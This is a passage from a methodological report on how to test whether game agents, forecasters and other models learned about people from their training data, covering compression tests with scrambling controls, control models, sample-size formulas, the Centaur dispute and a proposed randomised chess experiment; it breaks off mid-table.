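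The scores can also miss knowledge that a model has. A transformer trained on games of Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained copy, and 0.62 for telling boards apart, compared with 0.84. Yet when the team fine-tuned both networks to judge which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so training had clearly taught the model something useful about the board. A tester should therefore also measure how well the model learns new tasks that depend on the state.

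### Adapting the test to human regularities

No one appears to have used this test to look for knowledge of people, but it would suit a model that forecasts electricity demand. The state could be whether people have the day off. The tester fine-tunes the model to label days from their hourly demand, using 100 examples in which every day off has low demand and every working day has high demand. The rules "people have the day off" and "demand is low" fit these examples equally well.

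The test uses days on which the rules disagree. On a very cold public holiday, heating can keep demand high, while demand may be low on a mild working day. The score is:

effect = p("day off" | holiday, high demand) − p("day off" | working day, low demand).

Suppose the model gives the label "day off" to 80% of the cold holidays and 15% of the mild working days, an effect of 0.65. An untrained copy gives it to 30% and 70%, an effect of −0.40. The copy has extended the rule about total demand, while the trained model has extended a rule closer to the human one. To follow Vafa and colleagues more closely, the tester would assign random labels to several kinds of day, such as working days, Saturdays and public holidays, and repeat this many times.

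The trained model may have learned only that demand rises steeply at seven on working mornings. The tester can make this less likely by fine-tuning on offices and testing on schools, shops and factories with different hours. Running the test on a forecaster trained only on physical series, such as river levels and wind speeds, would also help. If that model does equally well, the ability probably comes from recognising shapes in a curve and has little to do with people.

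The tester has to choose in advance which human state to look for, and a failed test does not show what the model learned instead. Vafa and colleagues found one likely answer in networks trained on Othello, which tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. A forecasting model may similarly treat a strike and a public holiday as the same event if both reduce demand in the same way, because distinguishing them would not improve its forecasts.

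## Compressing human text as a test

A tester can score any model that predicts sequences by how small it could make a file of human writing, without asking the model any questions. Electricity demand and satellite images record what people do, but writing also records what they want, believe and hide from each other. The test is simple to run, but a tester can easily misread the score because much of what makes text compressible has nothing to do with people.

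### From predictions to file sizes

A compressor shrinks a file by using short codes for likely content and long codes for unlikely content, so any model that returns probabilities can act as a compressor, usually through arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the string "AIXI".

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. In this example, only A, I and X can occur. The model first gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The encoder keeps that part and divides it again. After an A, the model gives A a probability of 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2, so "AI" gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last two letters of "AIXI", the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341.

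The encoder then describes a place inside this interval in binary. Each bit halves the range from 0 to 1, with a 0 keeping the lower half and a 1 the upper half. The bits 0101010 narrow it to between 0.328 and 0.336, which lies inside the final interval, so the code is seven bits long. A decoder with the same model can recover the letters from the code. This range is below 0.45, so the first letter must be A, and the decoder finds the remaining letters the same way.

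The width of the final interval, 0.019, is the probability that the model gave to the whole string. The log loss is −log₂ 0.019, or 5.7 bits, and the code is never more than two bits longer than that. For a long file the extra bits don't matter, so the tester can skip the encoding and add up the log loss:

code length ≈ Σ −log₂ p(next symbol | all earlier symbols).

Ordinary text uses one byte, or eight bits, for each English letter, so "AIXI" takes 32 bits. Most of the reduction from 32 bits to seven comes from limiting the alphabet to three letters. Treating those letters as equally likely gives a log loss of 6.3 bits, and the model's predictions reduce that by about 0.6 bits.

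To compare files of different lengths, testers divide the total by the number of bytes in the original. Dividing again by eight gives the compression rate:

compression rate = bits per byte / 8.

Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes takes 8 bits per byte, a compression rate of 100%. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2023 to 0.6032 bits per byte, a rate of 7.5%.

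Many models predict tokens instead of bytes, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Testers should therefore always compare models by bits per byte or per character, not bits per token. On the same articles, the language model Qwen needed fewer bits per byte than ChatGLM3 (0.62 against 0.67), although it needed more bits per token (2.75 against 2.70). Bits per byte are still not comparable between languages, because the usual encoding takes one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic one and three for a Chinese character.

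### Which models can take the test

To take this test directly, a model must accept text as a sequence and return a probability for each possible next symbol. A network that predicts raw bytes can do this even if all its training data was sound or images. AlphaZero cannot, because it accepts only grids that describe a board, and V-JEPA cannot, because it assigns no probabilities.

A tester could build an adapter, extra layers that convert text into input the network accepts and the network's output into probabilities for letters. But the tester has to train the adapter on text, so the adapter may learn much of what the test is meant to find in the network.

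*As Good as New* (2020) shows that relearning only the embeddings of GPT-2, an English language model, is enough for it to predict Italian and Dutch text well. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token. With 30,000 tokens, the embeddings of the smallest GPT-2 contain about 23 million adjustable numbers, which is plenty for learning a vocabulary. The rest of the network had already been trained on English, so the result does not show that embeddings could do this alone.

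A network that was not originally trained on language has to learn almost everything about text from the new training. In *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), a network trained on piano music received new, random embeddings for text. Its perplexity began at about 500, but it then learned faster than a network that started from random weights. After two passes through the text, its perplexity was 11.8% lower than the other network's, a gain of about 0.18 bits per token.

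Such a gain could come from structure that music shares with language, rather than from information about people. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) reports that networks first trained on music or computer code later predicted Spanish much better than networks first trained on random data. Music and code both contain patterns within patterns, as sentences do. A tester who needs an adapter should therefore fit the same one to an untrained copy of the network and to a copy trained on structured data that people did not produce.

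The origin of the network's weights also matters. Zhang and colleagues based their chess model, Allie, on GPT-2 and gave it new embeddings for chess moves. If an adapter made Allie good at predicting English again, it might only be recovering what GPT-2 had learned from the web.

### What ordinary compressors achieve

Delétang and colleagues tested standard compression programs on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. They compressed the file whole and also in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, because their neural networks could handle only short passages. The rates were:

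| Program | Designed for | Whole file | 2,048-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | any data | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| LZMA2 | any data | 23.0% | 50.0% |
| PNG | images | 42.9% | 80.6% |
| FLAC | sound | 89.5% | 88.9% |

None of these programs contains any knowledge of people. When a recent string of letters recurs, gzip replaces it with a short reference to the earlier copy, and it gives common symbols shorter codes. PNG uses the same method after a step designed for pixels, so an image format can compress an encyclopedia to less than half its size. The Wikipedia file also contains much repetitive formatting code, which makes it easier to compress than plain prose.

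A model's compression of human text has to be compared with a baseline, such as gzip, run on the same passages with the same chunk length. Chunk length matters because gzip compresses less well when it has less earlier text to refer to. If an unfamiliar model compressed this file to 45% of its original size, it would have done worse than gzip on the whole file and only slightly better than gzip in chunks, so the result would not show that the model knew a good deal about human writing.

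### Models that have never seen human data

Beating gzip is not enough either. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network with 300 million parameters without any real data. Each training sequence came from a random program in which 8 to 32 variables affect one another and produce one byte at each step. Since no program was repeated, the network could predict a sequence only by inferring its pattern from the bytes so far.

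The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first it did no better than guessing, at 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, it used between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, which is 11% to 30% of the original size. These figures are for the next byte at that point, not an average over the whole text. The same frozen network also compressed source code, proteins and recorded speech better than gzip.

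The network therefore learned the patterns of each language during the test. A low rate on a long text shows that a model is good at finding patterns, but is weak evidence of what it knew beforehand. A little information about natural language did leak into the training, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs partly by how well the trained network predicted natural language. This affected which patterns the network trained on, but did not expose it to any words.

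*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different method. One network wrote short programs, and a second learned to predict their output. The first earned rewards for programs that matched what the second was currently learning. As the researchers used more computing power for this training, the second network's predictions of ordinary web text improved smoothly, although neither network had trained on any. The models were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. An earlier study, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), found that a network trained on the output of random computations scored below 8 bits per character on all six simple datasets it was tested on, and that larger networks did better.

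Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement by dividing what a model can learn into universal structure, such as copying and nesting, and contingent information, such as particular facts and symbols. Computation alone can produce examples of universal structure, but contingent information has to come from the world. Facts about human culture are contingent, as is the spelling of every English word. A test of exposure to people should therefore try to remove the universal part from the score.

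The same team also trained networks on artificial grammars, which are sets of random rules for nesting symbols, and these networks predicted text and code better than the self-play networks did. A theorem prover trained only on formal proofs has also been trained on strictly nested expressions, so it might do fairly well on English for the same reason. When the team trained a self-play network further on real text, it learned faster than a network that started with random weights, so fast learning through an adapter is not evidence of earlier exposure to human data.

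### Compressing one kind of data after training on another

Delétang and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text could compress images and speech. They cut photographs into small greyscale patches and recordings into short clips, each 2,048 bytes long. The table gives the rates in chunks:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% |
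| PNG | 80.6% | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| FLAC | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, beat the specialised programs on both images and speech. (The paper's abstract gives even lower rates, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Chinchilla's developers had trained it on text, so Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to learning within each chunk. Knowledge of photographs is an unlikely explanation. Similarly, a model trained on photographs could compress text well without knowing anything about writers.

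The small network had trained only on Wikipedia, including the first tenth of the test file, and it more than doubled the size of the images. Its rate of 215.8% means 17.3 bits per byte, compared with 8 if every byte value were given the same probability. The network gave high probabilities to letters and tiny ones to most other bytes, so it needed many bits to encode each of those other bytes when it appeared.

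Li and colleagues got very different results for large models. They gave language models the bytes of news photographs and radio recordings, and every model they tested expanded both kinds of data, to between 146% and 212% of the original size. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached 182% on images, compared with 53% in the earlier study. The images were about equally hard to compress, since gzip reduced them to 65% of their original size in one study and 69% in the other. The difference probably comes from how the researchers fed in the bytes. Delétang and colleagues turned each byte into an ordinary text character and separately stored the bit lost in the conversion, while Li and colleagues used special tokens that language models reserve for raw bytes and probably see rarely in training.

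If a tester feeds human text into a model of sounds or proteins and the compressed file is larger than the original, the encoding may be at fault. The tester can check by encoding something simple and repetitive in the same way. If the model cannot compress even that, its failure on human text is not evidence that it lacks social knowledge.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the one a tester needs. They trained small networks, with up to about 20 million parameters, on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these. They tested each network on a gigabyte of data from sources it had not seen. The test text came from Reddit, a discussion site where people argue, give advice and tell stories about each other.

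The best network compressed the Reddit posts to 21.7% of their original size, compared with 39.4% for gzip and 28.6% for LZMA2. But networks trained only on sound or only on images did not beat the standard programs on text. Adding images or sound to the text training data did not help either. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text did better on Reddit than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and 82.5 gigabytes of images or sound.

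The sound-trained networks learned from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of people speaking in many languages. They may have learned the rhythm of human speech in detail, but the text test would not detect this because sound waves and text have almost no byte patterns in common. A poor score on text is therefore only weak evidence that a model has had no exposure to people.

These networks, trained on human voices, compressed text poorly, while the network that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on random programs compressed it well. The comparison isn't fair, because one kind of network processed about 4,000 bytes at a time and the other processed a million. Still, it shows that a text compression test can rank a model with less exposure to people above models with more.

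### Raw and size-adjusted rates

All the rates in the last table are raw, which means that they count only the compressed file. Someone who wants to decompress the file also needs the model. An adjusted rate therefore adds the size of the model:

adjusted rate = (compressed size + model size) / original size.

Delétang and colleagues allow two bytes per parameter, so Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. This brings its adjusted rate on one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 14,008%, which makes it impractical for saving disk space. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also report adjusted rates, but their largest network takes up only 40 megabytes, which adds 4 percentage points.

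The raw rate is the relevant one for testing social knowledge, because the test is meant to measure what a model already contains. The adjusted rate counts the model's size against it, so a large model that had learned a lot about people would look worse than gzip.

A model can also achieve a good raw rate by memorising the test file. Chinchilla's training data, for example, included Wikipedia. Li and colleagues measured the effect of familiar text by compressing versions of the same 500 Wikipedia articles from 2017 to 2023. For the largest LLaMA model, whose training data came mostly from 2020 or earlier, the rate rose from about 3.6% for the versions up to 2022 to 4.7% for those from 2023. The rate for gzip barely changed, so the newer versions were not inherently harder to compress. As with Lean proofs, the tester needs text that is newer than the model's training data and written by people.

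### Scrambling the text

Several controls can separate the knowledge a model already had from what it inferred during the test. No published study appears to have combined them to test a model for social knowledge, so the numbers below are invented.

The simplest control is to shuffle the text. Shuffling all the bytes preserves only the frequency of each character. Shuffling whole words also preserves spelling, but removes most of the grammar and meaning. Suppose a model needs 2.2 bits per byte for the original text, 2.3 with the words shuffled and 4.5 with the bytes shuffled. Nearly all of its advantage on the original over the byte-shuffled text then comes from spelling, and the result would not justify saying that the model had learned anything from what the sentences describe.

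A better control for earlier exposure is to permute the byte codes. The tester replaces, for example, every "e" with "k" and every "k" with "w", using the same random substitutions throughout. This preserves every repetition and pattern of nesting, so gzip should do almost exactly as well as before. A model that learns everything during the test should also do about as well. But a model that predicts "h" after "t" because it was trained on English will compress the text less well.

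Suppose two models both need 2.2 bits per byte for the original text. On the permuted text, the first needs 2.25 bits per byte and the second needs 3.1. The second model was probably trained on English, or something very like it. The first may simply be good at finding patterns.

This control is more complicated for a model trained on sound, which predicts that each byte will be numerically close to the last. The codes for lower-case letters all lie between 97 and 122, so a permutation over all 256 byte values would scatter them and make the text harder to compress for a reason unrelated to English. The tester can avoid most of this by swapping lower-case letters only with each other, and should repeat the test with many permutations. If the model reads tokens, permuting letters also splits familiar words into many more tokens, so the test works best on models that read bytes.

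The passages also need to be short, because a model can learn from a passage as it compresses it. In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, most models' compression rates fell quickly within 2,048 bytes as they picked up the patterns of a sequence. With a long enough text, a capable model could break the cipher and then use what it has already learned about English. The most extreme case of this learning is a program by Fabrice Bellard that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used as a baseline. It starts with an untrained network and updates the weights as it compresses. Its overall rate on the gigabyte of Reddit posts was 20.4%, slightly better than that of the network trained on text beforehand.

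The tester should therefore freeze the weights, clear the model's memory between passages, and report the loss separately for early and late bytes. An advantage in the first few hundred bytes is more likely to come from training. All the models should get the same amount of context. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* by limiting every model to 1,900 tokens. The early bytes leave little room for a story about a false belief, which takes several sentences to set up and needs roughly a few hundred bytes at minimum.

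### Matching people with objects

A model that was clearly trained on English may have been trained only on instruction manuals. To test for social knowledge, the tester can write passages about people and match each with a passage about objects. For example, "Mara waited until her brother had left, then put the letter back in the drawer" could be matched with "The pump ran until the upper tank had drained, then sent the water back to the boiler." The two sets should have similar sentence lengths and grammar, equally common words, and the same amount of repetition.

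The matching will never be perfect, so the tester also runs a simple baseline on both sets. This could be a program that predicts each byte from the few before it, fitted to separate text with equal amounts of both kinds. The tester then compares how much the model saves over the baseline on each set:

effect = (baseline − model, people) − (baseline − model, objects).

With invented results in bits per byte:

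| Passages | Baseline | Model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| About people | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| About objects | 2.35 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| Difference | | | 0.15 |

The model's advantage over the baseline is 0.15 bits per byte larger on passages about people than on the other set. This difference in differences removes anything that makes one set easier for both the baseline and the model, and any general skill that helps the model equally on both sets. An effect of 0.15 changes the compression rate by less than two percentage points, but it adds up to 60 bits over a 400-byte passage.

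Some of that effect could still come from patterns the baseline is too simple to use. For example, passages about people may repeat names at longer distances. The tester can check by permuting the letters in both sets and rerunning everything. If the savings are then 0.06 for people and 0.04 for objects, 0.02 of the effect does not depend on recognising English, and the remaining 0.13 does.

Any standard compressor can also serve as a check on individual items. Delétang and colleagues show how to turn one into a predictor. If L(x) is the compressed length of a text x in bits, the probability of a continuation b is proportional to

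2^(L(x) − L(x followed by b)).

A tester can add each of two possible endings to a story and see which version gzip compresses to a smaller size. If the socially correct ending reliably produces the smaller file, it probably repeats a phrase from earlier in the passage, and the tester should rewrite the item.

### Social knowledge or vocabulary?

The remaining gain of 0.13 bits per byte could come from predicting the spelling of words such as "brother" and "waited". A network trained on novels would probably do better on passages about people than one trained on repair manuals, even if neither could track the events in a story. Shuffling the words within each passage tests for this, because it keeps the vocabulary but removes most of the information about who did what. If the gain is still 0.10 after shuffling, vocabulary accounts for most of it. The other 0.03 could come from grammar, since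 stories about people use more pronouns and verbs such as "said" and "thought".

The compression rate is also very insensitive to abilities like theory of mind. Take a 400-byte version of the Sally-Anne story that ends with the place where Sally looks. At 2.2 bits per byte, the whole story takes 880 bits. Suppose one model gives "basket" and "box" equal probability at the end, and another models the story well enough to give "basket" a probability of 0.75. The second model saves log₂(0.75 / 0.5), or 0.58 bits, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the total and less than it would save by predicting commas slightly better.

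The tester could make this a proper false-belief test by scoring only the final word and comparing a version in which Sally sees the marble move with one in which she does not. But a model has to read English stories to pass, and researchers can test such a model with ordinary questions. The models this method is meant for are least able to use the informative part of the story.

Huang and colleagues provide the best argument for taking compression more seriously. They tested 31 public language models and found that those that compressed text better also scored higher on 12 benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and the average score. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, such as when they compared compression of computer code with scores on general knowledge. This supports using writing about people to test for social knowledge.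 But all the models were well-trained language models that could already spell, so differences between them could reflect subtler knowledge. Huang and colleagues warn that their finding may not apply to models that have yet to develop the abilities being tested, and a network trained on proteins or piano music is an extreme example.

Compression is more useful for finding out whether a model's training data included any human writing. Suppose the developers of a theorem prover say that it was trained only on formal proofs. If the prover predicts short English passages well and does much worse once the letters are permuted, its training data probably included some English, perhaps in the comments of Lean files. If it also does better on passages about people than on matched passages about objects, the English probably didn't come from comments about algebra, and the tester should ask the developers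 what else was in the data.

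## Control models, sample sizes and the claim a score supports

Every test of social knowledge needs control models, which are models whose exposure to human data the tester knows. A network trained only on random programs compressed English well, and a network with random weights predicted facts about Chinese cities almost as well as a trained one. Researchers could recognise these results as warnings about what a good score shows because they knew what, if anything, each network had learned from.

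### Three control models

Ideally, the tester trains two new copies of the model's design, one on human data, such as recorded games, and one only on machine-generated data, such as self-play. A third copy keeps its random starting weights. The copy trained on human data should score clearly higher than the other two. These invented scores show how three tests might turn out:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C |
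|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human data | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Trained on machine-generated data | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Untrained | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Model of interest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model of interest scores 0.30 on all three tests, but only the score on test A is evidence that it has learned about people. Test B does not detect human data even in a model that certainly trained on it, so the tester can conclude nothing from the 0.30, even though it is the highest score on that test. Test C detects training of any kind, so it probably measures skill at the task.

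The human data must include the social fact under test. For a false-belief test, a network trained on human chess games would be a poor control. A better one would be trained on games in which rivals sometimes don't see everything that happens. The tester can also hand-code the ability into a model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

The tester should also check whether any program used to generate training games imitates people, because if it does, the second copy learns about people indirectly. Both copies should get the same amount of training. The tester should train several of each, starting from different random weights, because two runs of the same training can produce different scores.

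Few testers can afford to retrain a large model several times. In chess, they can use Maia and Leela as a ready-made pair of controls. In other domains, they can fine-tune a copy of the model on human data and compare it with the original.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, made this comparison with language models fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Fine-tuning reduced log loss by an average of 0.27 bits per choice across their eight main models, and from 1.05 to 0.76 bits in the smallest Qwen3 model. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model 23 times larger had a loss only 0.03 bits lower than the smallest fine-tuned one. The score therefore depended far more on training on human choices than on model size.

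This was true only for experiments like those in the training data. On 18 new experiments, just three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. A tester who used only those new experiments might wrongly conclude that the other 11 had never been trained on human choices.

### How many positions a test needs

Differences between skill groups in chess are often only a few percentage points, and small samples can produce or hide such differences by chance. To compare an agent's move-matching accuracy in two groups, the tester needs roughly

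n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

positions in each group. Here p is the accuracy and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With an accuracy near 40% and a difference of one percentage point, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0001, or about 37,600 positions per group. Detecting half a point would take four times as many.

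The formula assumes that positions are independent, but those from one game share the same players and often the same plans. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of positions per game and ρ is the correlation between an agent's successes within a game. With 50 positions per game and an assumed correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The tester then needs about 74,500 positions per group, or 1,490 games. A tester who stopped at 37,600 positions would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

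The correlation strongly affects how many games are needed, so the tester should estimate it from a pilot sample. If the correlation were 0.05, each group would need about 2,600 games. The Maia study had 10,000 games per group, enough under the original assumption to detect a difference of about 0.4 points. If some people play many of the games, the tester should also allow for the correlation between games by the same player.

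Showing that accuracy peaks at a middle skill level takes two comparisons, one with weaker players and one with stronger players. If each has 80% power, the chance that both succeed could be as low as 60%.

Comparing two models takes fewer positions if both are tested on the same ones, because only the positions where exactly one model is right affect the difference. If that happens in 20% of positions, detecting a one-percentage-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0001, or about 15,700 positions, before the correction for games.

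### Removing the question

Control models can show that a test detects training on human data, but not which part of the input a model used. To find out, the tester can remove the part that poses the question. If the model still gets the right answers, it has another way of reaching them.

This control is central to a dispute over Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a transcript of the instructions and what the participant has seen and chosen so far. For participants whose data was not used in training, its average log loss was 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.84 for Llama and 0.81 for psychologists'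 specialised models.

Xie and Zhu (*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, 2025) argued that much of this advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Suppose people choosing between two buttons press the same one as last time in 80% of trials. A model with no information about what the buttons do can give a repeat an 80% chance on every trial. Its log loss is then 0.72 bits per trial, compared with 1 bit for giving each button a 50% chance.

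Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They either removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the participants' past choices. With the instructions missing or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only past choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

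The order to output J is weak evidence for this conclusion. The participants never received that order, and the transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a model that predicts their choices should ignore it. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because the rest of the transcript reveals much of the task. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees, and the transcript still describes each tree and how many points planting it would have earned. The choices-only result is better evidence of a shortcut. But Centaur's predictions were worse in all three conditions than with the full transcript, so it did use some of what Liu and Ding removed.

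Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of the test on their eight main models, which had trained on the same data as Centaur. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (log₂ k − loss after removal) / (log₂ k − original loss),

where k is the number of options. With two options, guessing costs 1 bit. If a model's loss rises from 0.60 to 0.70 bits, it retains 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of its advantage. The averages over 27 experiments were:

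| What the model received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with placeholders such as "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions, the models also received a minimal list of possible responses. Past choices were enough for good predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu studied, but not on average. These models relied mainly on what participants had seen and the results of their choices.

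The negative numbers suggest that the test measured more than the effect of losing information. A model that had only lost information could match random guessing by giving every option the same probability. These models did worse, probably because they had never trained on transcripts full of placeholders and made confident predictions anyway. A fairer check is to train a new copy on past choices alone. If it predicts nearly as well as the full model, a model can score well without seeing the question.

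Two of Centaur's creators, Binz and Schulz, have since built another model, CORE. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they call Centaur a black box and describe a good fit to people's choices as "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of human cognition. CORE has about 450,000 parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion, and combines a few established principles of learning and memory. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although it had trained on other sessions from the same studies.

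CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. When Binz and Schulz used it to simulate participants, it reproduced all 11 published effects they tested on exploration, but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement. They suggest that many of the effects in the second group depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory. A model can therefore predict choices in experiments very well while lacking much of what people know about each other.

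Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than producing a whole session of human-like choices, because the model is given the person's actual earlier choices before each prediction. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur make its own choices in a task where the better option changes partway through. In some runs it never adapted to the change, although it had predicted people's recorded choices well. A tester can run the same check on a game agent by having it play complete games and comparing those games with people's.

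Another control changes whose behaviour the model has to predict. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it. Binz and colleagues had given Centaur a task in which participants predict how a person or an artificial agent will play simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time for people and 35% for artificial agents, and the original participants showed a similar difference. Centaur's predictions in these games were therefore specific to people. But a copy trained on machines' choices might be just as specific to machines, so this control does not replace the three control models.

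For a system without language, the part of the input that carries the social fact takes the place of the question. In the grid game where a screen sometimes blocks a rival's view, that part is the timing of the screen. Deleting the screen could confuse the agent, so the tester should replace its timing with the timing from another round chosen at random, and still score the agent against the original answers. Suppose the agent chooses correctly in 78% of rounds with the true timing and 71% with the replaced timing, and guessing gives 50%. The agent keeps 21 of its 28 percentage points above guessing, or 75%, so most of that advantage does not depend on what the rival saw.

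### What evaluations of social prediction measure

A score that survives these controls can still support the wrong claim, because predicting people can mean several things. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, audited 113 works on social world models, which predict how another person or agent will respond to a possible action. They sorted the 106 works with a classifiable evaluation by what the main one measured. The last column gives an equivalent for a chess agent:

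| What the evaluation measures | Works | Chess equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring someone's current state | 25 | Judging whether a player has noticed a threat |
| Success at a task | 40 | Beating the player |
| Predicting what follows recorded actions | 32 | Predicting replies in archived games |
| A person's response to an assigned action | 9 | Choosing a move for the agent and recording the reply |

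Success in one row does not imply success in another. AlphaZero could beat nearly anyone and still predict their replies badly, because strong moves work against most replies.

Only two of the nine works in the last row also scored a forecast of the response. In one, an educational game chose its next teaching step at random, and the researchers tested how well models predicted what learners did next. In the other, people watched randomly assigned demonstrations of a robot succeeding or failing, and a model predicted how much they would trust the robot with other tasks. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on large language models and found none that scored such a forecast. They found these two works in a late search for this kind of study, and their sample does not cover the whole field, so the counts do not show how rare such experiments are.

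### Observed and assigned actions

Predictions from recorded games can be accurate and still mislead an agent that uses them to choose its moves. Jiang and Wang give the example of negotiators who concede when they already expect agreement. A model could learn from the negotiators' conversations that agreement follows concessions, although conceding might not help in other situations.

The same thing can happen in chess. Suppose half of all players are careless and fall for a certain trap 60% of the time, while careful players fall for it 20% of the time. People who know their opponents set the trap mostly against careless ones, who are the opponents in 80% of the recorded games where it is set. Across all those recorded games, the trap works 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% of the time. If an agent set it against everyone, the trap would work only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of the time.

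Statisticians write the first quantity as P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after history h and an observed action a. The second is P(Y | h, do(a)), where do(a) means someone sets the action regardless of what would normally have led to it. The two would be equal if the history included everything that affected both the choice of action and the response. Game records rarely include what players know about each other, so the simplest solution is to assign the action at random.

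### A randomised experiment with human opponents

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment in which a negotiating system either makes a concession or justifies its existing offer, and a model forecasts the reply. They have not run it. A tester could adapt it to a chess agent as follows:

1. Find positions where the agent has two moves of almost equal strength, one that invites a tempting mistake and one quiet move. Use one such position per player, selected by a rule fixed in advance. Tell players beforehand that the program may choose at random between similar moves.
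2. Define the response. It could be 1 if the player's next move lowers their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and 0 otherwise.
3. Prepare three forecasts of that response. One uses only the game so far, another uses only the average mistake rate after each type of move, and the full forecast uses both the game and the agent's candidate move. Since the agent has no output for this, fit small readouts to its internal activity for the first and last. Fit everything on separate players, then freeze it.
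4. Record the forecasts for both candidate moves, then toss a coin to decide which one to play.
5. Score each forecast p against the response y with the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better.

Suppose the forecast from the game alone is 0.30, the average for the chosen type of move is 0.40 and the full forecast is 0.60. If the player makes the mistake, the scores are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16, so the full forecast is better than the other two by 0.33 and 0.20. If the player avoids the mistake, it is worse by 0.27 and 0.20.

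The tester averages these differences over all players. The full forecast has to beat both of the others, with each 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. Beating the forecast from the game alone shows that information about the agent's move helps. If the full forecast also beats the average for each type of move, its accuracy comes from more than the fact that traps cause more mistakes.

Using one turn per player avoids correlated positions. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 860 players are enough to estimate their average to within 0.02.

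Some players will lose their connection before replying, perhaps more often in difficult positions. Jiang and Wang suggest calculating the best and worst results that the missing replies could produce. Suppose 980 of 1,000 players reply, with an average improvement of 0.030, and each missing reply would have contributed either 0.33 or −0.27. The average for all 1,000 would then be between 0.024 and 0.036, so the missing replies could not reverse the result.

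The tester should also fit the readouts to the three control models. If a self-play network does as well as the agent, the forecasts probably reflect how hard the positions are. If the agent does better, it has learned something about how people respond to its moves. That is closer to the ability that worried Kumar and Garrabrant than predicting archived games is. A higher score would still not show that the agent can steer a person over a whole game. In the study of the educational game, a model with better forecasts led to a teaching policy that earned less reward.

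### What each result supports

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on evaluating AI models, distinguishes performance on a task from competence, the underlying ability. Performance can have other causes, so each result below has a rival explanation, even when the control models behave as expected:

| Result | Claim it supports | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
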